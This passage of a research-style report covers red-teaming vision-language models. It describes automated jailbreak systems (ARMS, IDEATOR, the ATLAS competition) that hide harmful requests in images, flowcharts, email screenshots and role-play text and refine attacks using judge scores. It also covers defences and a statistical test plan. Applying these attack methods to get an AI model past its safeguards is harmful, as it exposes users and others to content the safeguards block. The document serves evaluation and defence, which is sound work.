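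Malik and colleagues also tried warning the model in the prompt that the image might be altered. With the ordinary encoder, this made little difference under the strong attack.

PDA is probably less robust to adaptive attacks than its results suggest. Accuracy on VQA-v2 was 75% under the standard attack, 72% when the attack accounted for the random paraphrases, 70% when it accounted for the random splitting into simpler questions, and 74% when it accounted for both. An attack that accounts for both should lower accuracy at least as much as an attack that accounts for only one, so the search probably failed to find the best attacks.

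The evidence is strongest for robust encoders. The attackers had all the weights of the defended model, and the defence had no random step to obscure the gradient. Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks of up to 10,000 steps, and their robust models still resisted most of these attacks at ε = 8. Protection against untargeted errors was only partial, and all these tests used small open models.

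For injected instructions, the closest equivalent is Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker program, which rarely succeeded once the safeguards had improved. None of these methods deals directly with ordinary hallucination, which is the aim of training a model to leave gaps for unreadable characters. The table shows where each defence helps, based on the experiments where they exist and otherwise on how the defence works:

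| Defence | False description | Jailbreak | Injected instruction | Hallucination without an attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Little help against M-Attack-V2 | Leaves written requests readable | Leaves written instructions readable | No help | Some fine detail |
| Strong purification | Worked on older models against unprepared attackers | May remove pixel patterns, but not large text | May remove pixel patterns, but not large text | May make small text wrong | Computation and real detail |
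| Robust encoder | Partial protection, even against adaptive attacks | Weakens pixel patterns, but not written requests | Weakens pixel patterns, but not written instructions | Slightly worse | Retraining and some accuracy |
| PDA | Helped against weak attacks; untested on M-Attack | Untested | Untested | Untested | Up to 3.4 times the running time |
| Filter on extracted text | No help | Catches written requests, but misses objects | Helps only if it looks for instructions | No help | False alarms |
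| Safety training with pictures | No help | Should help with objects and scenes | Needs its own training examples | No help | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Training to leave gaps | No help | No help | No help | Helps with unreadable characters | Specially labelled documents |

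## What should a red team test that a text-only test would miss?

A text-only test can't show whether a model misdescribes an altered photograph, invents words on a blurred page, or answers a request in an image that it would refuse in text. Several teams have automated the search for jailbreaks that use pictures, but their systems count only harmful answers, so misreading an invoice would not lower a model's score.

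### ARMS chooses and combines attacks

*ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses among 17 attack algorithms, 11 of them new. Some hide a request in a picture of something ordinary, such as an email thread. Others draw the request as a diagram, build up to it over several turns, surround it with misleading examples or distort the image.

GPT-4o runs the program. It starts with a harmful request or writes requests based on the description of a risk. It then picks an attack, creates the image and text, and either modifies them with a second attack or sends them to the target. A judge model scores the target's answer for harm, and GPT-4o uses the score to revise the attack. This continues until the attack succeeds or 30 turns have passed.

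ARMS also has a memory, arranged as a grid with a row for each type of harm and a column for each attack. Each cell holds the most harmful result so far for that combination, so one successful trick can't fill the whole memory. For a new request, ARMS usually retrieves the three stored attacks that are most similar in harm type and wording. If it always did this, it might never find anything new, so it ignores the memory with probability

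ε*ᵢ* = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · e^(−λ(*i* − 1))

where *i* is the number of the request. (The ε in this "epsilon-greedy" search is a probability, not a perturbation budget.) The team set ε_min to 0.1, and ε_max and λ to 1. ARMS therefore always ignores the memory on the first request, does so 43% of the time on the second and 22% on the third, and soon settles near 10%. Over 60 requests, it works without the memory only about seven times.

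The memory seems to help a little. On 60 requests from StrongReject, a collection of harmful prompts, ARMS scored 95.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score fell to 89.4% when ARMS retrieved no stored attacks, and to 86.0% when λ was set to zero, which also makes ARMS ignore the memory every time. These two settings should be practically equivalent, so the three-point gap between them is probably chance, and the benefit of the memory is not much larger than that gap.

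The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4. SI-Attack shuffles the contents of FigStep's images and text, and X-Teaming is a text-only attack over several turns. The last column uses requests based on risks described by FINRA, a US financial regulator.

| Score (%) | StrongReject | JailbreakBench | JailbreakV | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request asked directly | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| FigStep | 1.7 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
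| SI-Attack | 43.3 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 38.8 |
| X-Teaming | 57.7 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| ARMS | 93.3 | 89.0 | 73.8 | 91.3 |

ARMS also scored 96.0% on web security risks and 75.4% on the EU AI Act, so it scored above 90% on three of six tests. For the other attacks, the published results on these two tests seem to have been swapped, because the percentages are possible only with the other test's number of requests. The first three columns give the average harm score on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than a strict success rate, while the FINRA column counts only answers with the highest of five ratings.

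ARMS did almost as well without images. When Chen and colleagues restricted it to text attacks, its StrongReject score fell from 95.2% to 88.5% on Claude 3.7 and from 93.1% to 85.4% on GPT-4o. They conclude that image attacks expose failures that text attacks can't. That may be true of some requests, but the restricted version also had fewer attacks to choose from, which could explain part of the drop.

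Red teams can also turn successful attacks into training data. The ARMS team paired about 30,000 successful attacks with explained refusals, then fine-tuned the open model InternVL3-38B on these and ordinary examples. ARMS's score against the fine-tuned model was lower than against the original, falling from 98.5% to 69.6% on StrongReject and from 87.7% to 29.2% on the EU AI Act requests. The model's scores hardly changed on two general tests of visual reasoning and fell from 44.0% to 40.5% on a third. These tests measure ability, so they don't show whether the model started refusing harmless questions about pictures.

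### IDEATOR has one model attack another

*IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues) uses one vision-language model to generate attacks on another. The attacking model produces a text prompt and a description of a picture, which an image generator draws. It analyses the target's answer to identify what went wrong, then tries again. The target receives only the current prompt, so it can't detect repeated rewordings of the same request.

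In the main test, MiniGPT-4 was both attacker and target. The attacker had seven fresh starts on each of 100 requests, with three rounds per start. Without an attack, MiniGPT-4 complied with 35% of the requests. When the team reviewed the answers by hand, the attack's success rate was 45% with one attempt and 94% with all 21. Three fresh starts without revision reached 64%, and one start with three rounds reached 68%, so the feedback added little to the benefit of trying three times.

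Image attacks alone succeeded 85% of the time, text attacks alone 86%, and the two combined 94%. But results differed by topic: the target rejected text attacks more often on crime, while image attacks did worse on hate speech and self-harm. Testing only one kind of input would therefore mislead a red team about which topics are safe.

Wang and colleagues also built a fixed set of attacks for comparing models. For the harder part of the set, they used Gemini models to attack GPT-4o mini and kept the successful examples. Those examples succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 46% on GPT-4o and 20% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini's result was the highest of the 11 models, but the attacks had been chosen because they worked on that model. A fixed set favours models unlike the one used to choose the attacks, even though every model gets the same prompts.

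### The ATLAS Challenge

A competition brings in attacks that a single team might not think of. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the ATLAS Challenge 2025, in which 86 teams submitted pairs of images and typed prompts.

In the first round, each team had to create a pair for each of 180 harmful requests from six risk categories. The targets were two small open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, and the teams had full access to both. The top 20 teams went on to a second round with 150 harder requests and a third model whose identity they didn't know. The typed part could contain at most 100 words. A judge model counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and matched the topic of the request. Each team's score was its average success rate across the models.

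The best score was 96.95% in the first round and 93.56% in the second. Among teams that reached the second round, the lowest score fell from 50% to 17.11%. The rankings also changed a great deal. The first-round winner came ninth in the second round, and the eventual winner had placed fifteenth in the first.

That eventual winner put each request in a flowchart and typed role-play instructions beside it. In the first round, the team had put more of those instructions in the picture and did poorly, which it attributes to the models understanding typed instructions better. The runner-up reported first-round results of 85.3% with a flowchart and 75.5% without one. The pictures seem to have helped, but much of the effect came from ordinary text jailbreaks.

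The third-placed team noticed that some first-round requests were not clearly harmful and a few were harmless, so it rewrote them to sound worse. As a result, teams were not all attacking the same requests, and the harmless originals couldn't have tested whether a model refuses harmful ones. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that a single judge model had difficulty with borderline answers. The competition shows that these small models were easy to jailbreak in many ways, but it gives little evidence about larger commercial models.

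### What a system card should separate

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which describes the model's tests and known risks, and a shorter safety overview. In the overview, OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming, while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI doesn't separate typed requests from pictures in this claim, so it could be true even if Astra improved greatly on text and not at all on page images.

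OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of a system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all injected instructions in a coding environment but not all of them on a graphical interface. Likewise, safe responses to typed requests do not establish that a model will respond safely to the same requests in page images.

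A card from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be much more informative about visual inputs if it gave separate results for the same requests presented as typed text, page images and PDFs. It would also need to state the image resolution and whether the PDFs contained stored text. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), an outside evaluation of seven models, does treat language-only and vision-language use as separate modes under one protocol.

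The studies of M-Attack, low-resolution pages and hallucinated text used different models, prompts and scoring. None of them tested all three together, and neither did ARMS, IDEATOR or ATLAS. A red team could do so with a fairly small experiment, though a developer may already have run one without publishing it.

### A test plan with 3,000 answers

The plan starts with 200 disallowed requests and 200 harmless questions on similar subjects. For example, a harmless question might ask for the maximum dose on a medicine leaflet. Each item comes in six versions, with the same wording throughout:

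| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Typed text | The baseline |
| Typed text with a blank image | Whether any image changes refusals |
| Sharp page image | Whether the model treats words in an image like typed words |
| Degraded page image | The effect of poor legibility |
| PDF of the degraded page, with stored text | Whether the stored text restores normal behaviour |
| PDF of the degraded page, without stored text | How the service handles a bad scan |

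This gives 2,400 answers per model. Another 600 come from 200 photographs, each shown in three versions: unaltered, with random noise, and altered with M-Attack-V2 at the same perturbation budget as the noise. The model describes each version. Scorers record separately whether the description includes the real subject and whether it includes the attacker's subject, since a model could mention both.

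For the documents, scorers should record refusal, accuracy and abstention separately. Abstention means that the model says it can't read the relevant text. Before the test, people who haven't seen the originals should mark which answers are still legible on the degraded pages, because abstaining is correct only when the answer is not. Suppose two models answer 100 harmless questions about degraded pages as follows:

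| Answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 70 |
| Said the text was unreadable | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong or invented | 3 | 23 |
| Refused as unsafe | 2 | 2 |

Both models are 70% accurate, but Model B gives nearly eight times as many false answers. That difference matters more to someone processing invoices than anything else in the table.

A jailbreak rate can be low partly because the model couldn't read some of the requests. If a model complies with 10 of 100 disallowed requests, refuses 60 and can't read the other 30, the jailbreak rate is 10%. Among the 70 requests it could read, the rate is 14%.

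This plan leaves out injected instructions, which need a separate test with an agent that has a task and tools to misuse.

### Why 200 requests?

Suppose a model complies with 20% of disallowed requests in text and 30% in images. If the red team uses different requests for each format, the number it needs per format is about

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two compliance rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Here *n* is 7.85 · (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or 291 requests per format. For rates of 45% and 55%, it rises to 389.

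Using the same requests in both formats is more efficient, because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others in any format. Let *b* be the share that the model refuses in text but answers in an image, and *c* the share for which the reverse is true. Then

*n* = 7.85 · [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

If *b* is 15% and *c* is 5%, the difference is again ten points, but 150 requests are enough. If *b* is 25% and *c* is 15%, the test needs 307.

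The plan makes three main comparisons: typed text with sharp images, sharp images with degraded ones, and PDFs with and without stored text. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm risk among the three raises the sample-size factor from 7.85 to 10.47 and the number of requests from 150 to 199.

Many published tests are smaller than this. The ARMS team used 60 requests per version, but by the first formula, a red team could need up to about 260 to distinguish ARMS's 95.2% with all its attacks from its 88.5% with text alone.

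Repeating a request doesn't solve the problem, because the answers tend to be similar. If answers to the same request have a correlation of 0.6, then 250 answers, five to each of 50 requests, give about as much information as 74 independent ones (250 / (1 + 4 × 0.6)).

### When the judge makes the difference

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. They liken an invalid comparison to a medical trial that compares one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. A larger sample would not fix the problem in either case.

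An automatic judge can favour one model even if it treats every answer by the same rules. If *p* is the true share of harmful answers, the judge reports

*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

where *s* is the share of harmful answers it catches and *f* is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 20% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of the first model's safe answers but 15% of the second's, because the second model discusses the topic at length before declining to help. The reported rates are 22% and 30%, although the models are equally safe.

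The same problem can affect two formats on one model, and it may have inflated the success rates on degraded pages in Song and colleagues' tests. People should therefore check a random sample of answers from every version, including answers the judge rated safe. The judge should also receive the original request.

High agreement between two judges can be weak evidence that their scores are reliable. GPT-4o and o3-mini both judged the answers when ARMS was tested on Claude 3.7. They gave the same score to 82% of the answers on StrongReject and 78% on the EU AI Act requests. But GPT-4o gave the top harm score to 78.3% and 76.9% of the answers on those tests, so a judge that gave every answer the top score without reading it would have agreed with GPT-4o almost as often as o3-mini did.

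### When only the best attack appears in the results

An attack's success rate over repeated attempts depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against Claude 3.7 on StrongReject, ARMS had a success rate of 25% by the second turn, over 80% by the tenth and 95% by the thirtieth. The second turn was the first in which it could query the target. When its individual attacks were used alone and without revision, the best scored 49.4% and the tenth best 5.0%.

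A red team can't predict the success rate of repeated attempts from the average success rate of a single attempt. If one request in ten always works and the others never do, the rate stays at 10% however many times each request is tried. If every request works a tenth of the time, 65% will have worked at least once after ten attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied.

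Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers and the attacker can stop at the first flagged answer, 30 safe answers have a 45% chance of producing at least one false success. This could affect ARMS, whose judge both guides the search and decides when it has succeeded. On GPT-4o, ARMS's success rate for the EU AI Act requests rose from 76.9% to 100% when o3-mini replaced GPT-4o as the judge. Chen and colleagues think o3-mini gives the attacker better feedback, which is plausible because the two judges reported similar overall rates for ARMS's attacks on Claude 3.7. Having a third judge rate the final answers would help show whether the increase is real.

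Choosing the best attack after the test creates another bias. Suppose a red team tries ten attacks on 50 requests each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%. If the results are independent, the highest measured rate will average about 29% by chance. The same bias occurs if the team tries several resolutions and reports only the most harmful one.

To avoid this, the team can use a separate set of perhaps 40 requests to choose its resolution and attacks, then run only those attacks at that resolution on the 200 requests in the plan. It can still report the worst case if it also gives the success rate of a single attempt and the number of attempts behind the worst-case figure.
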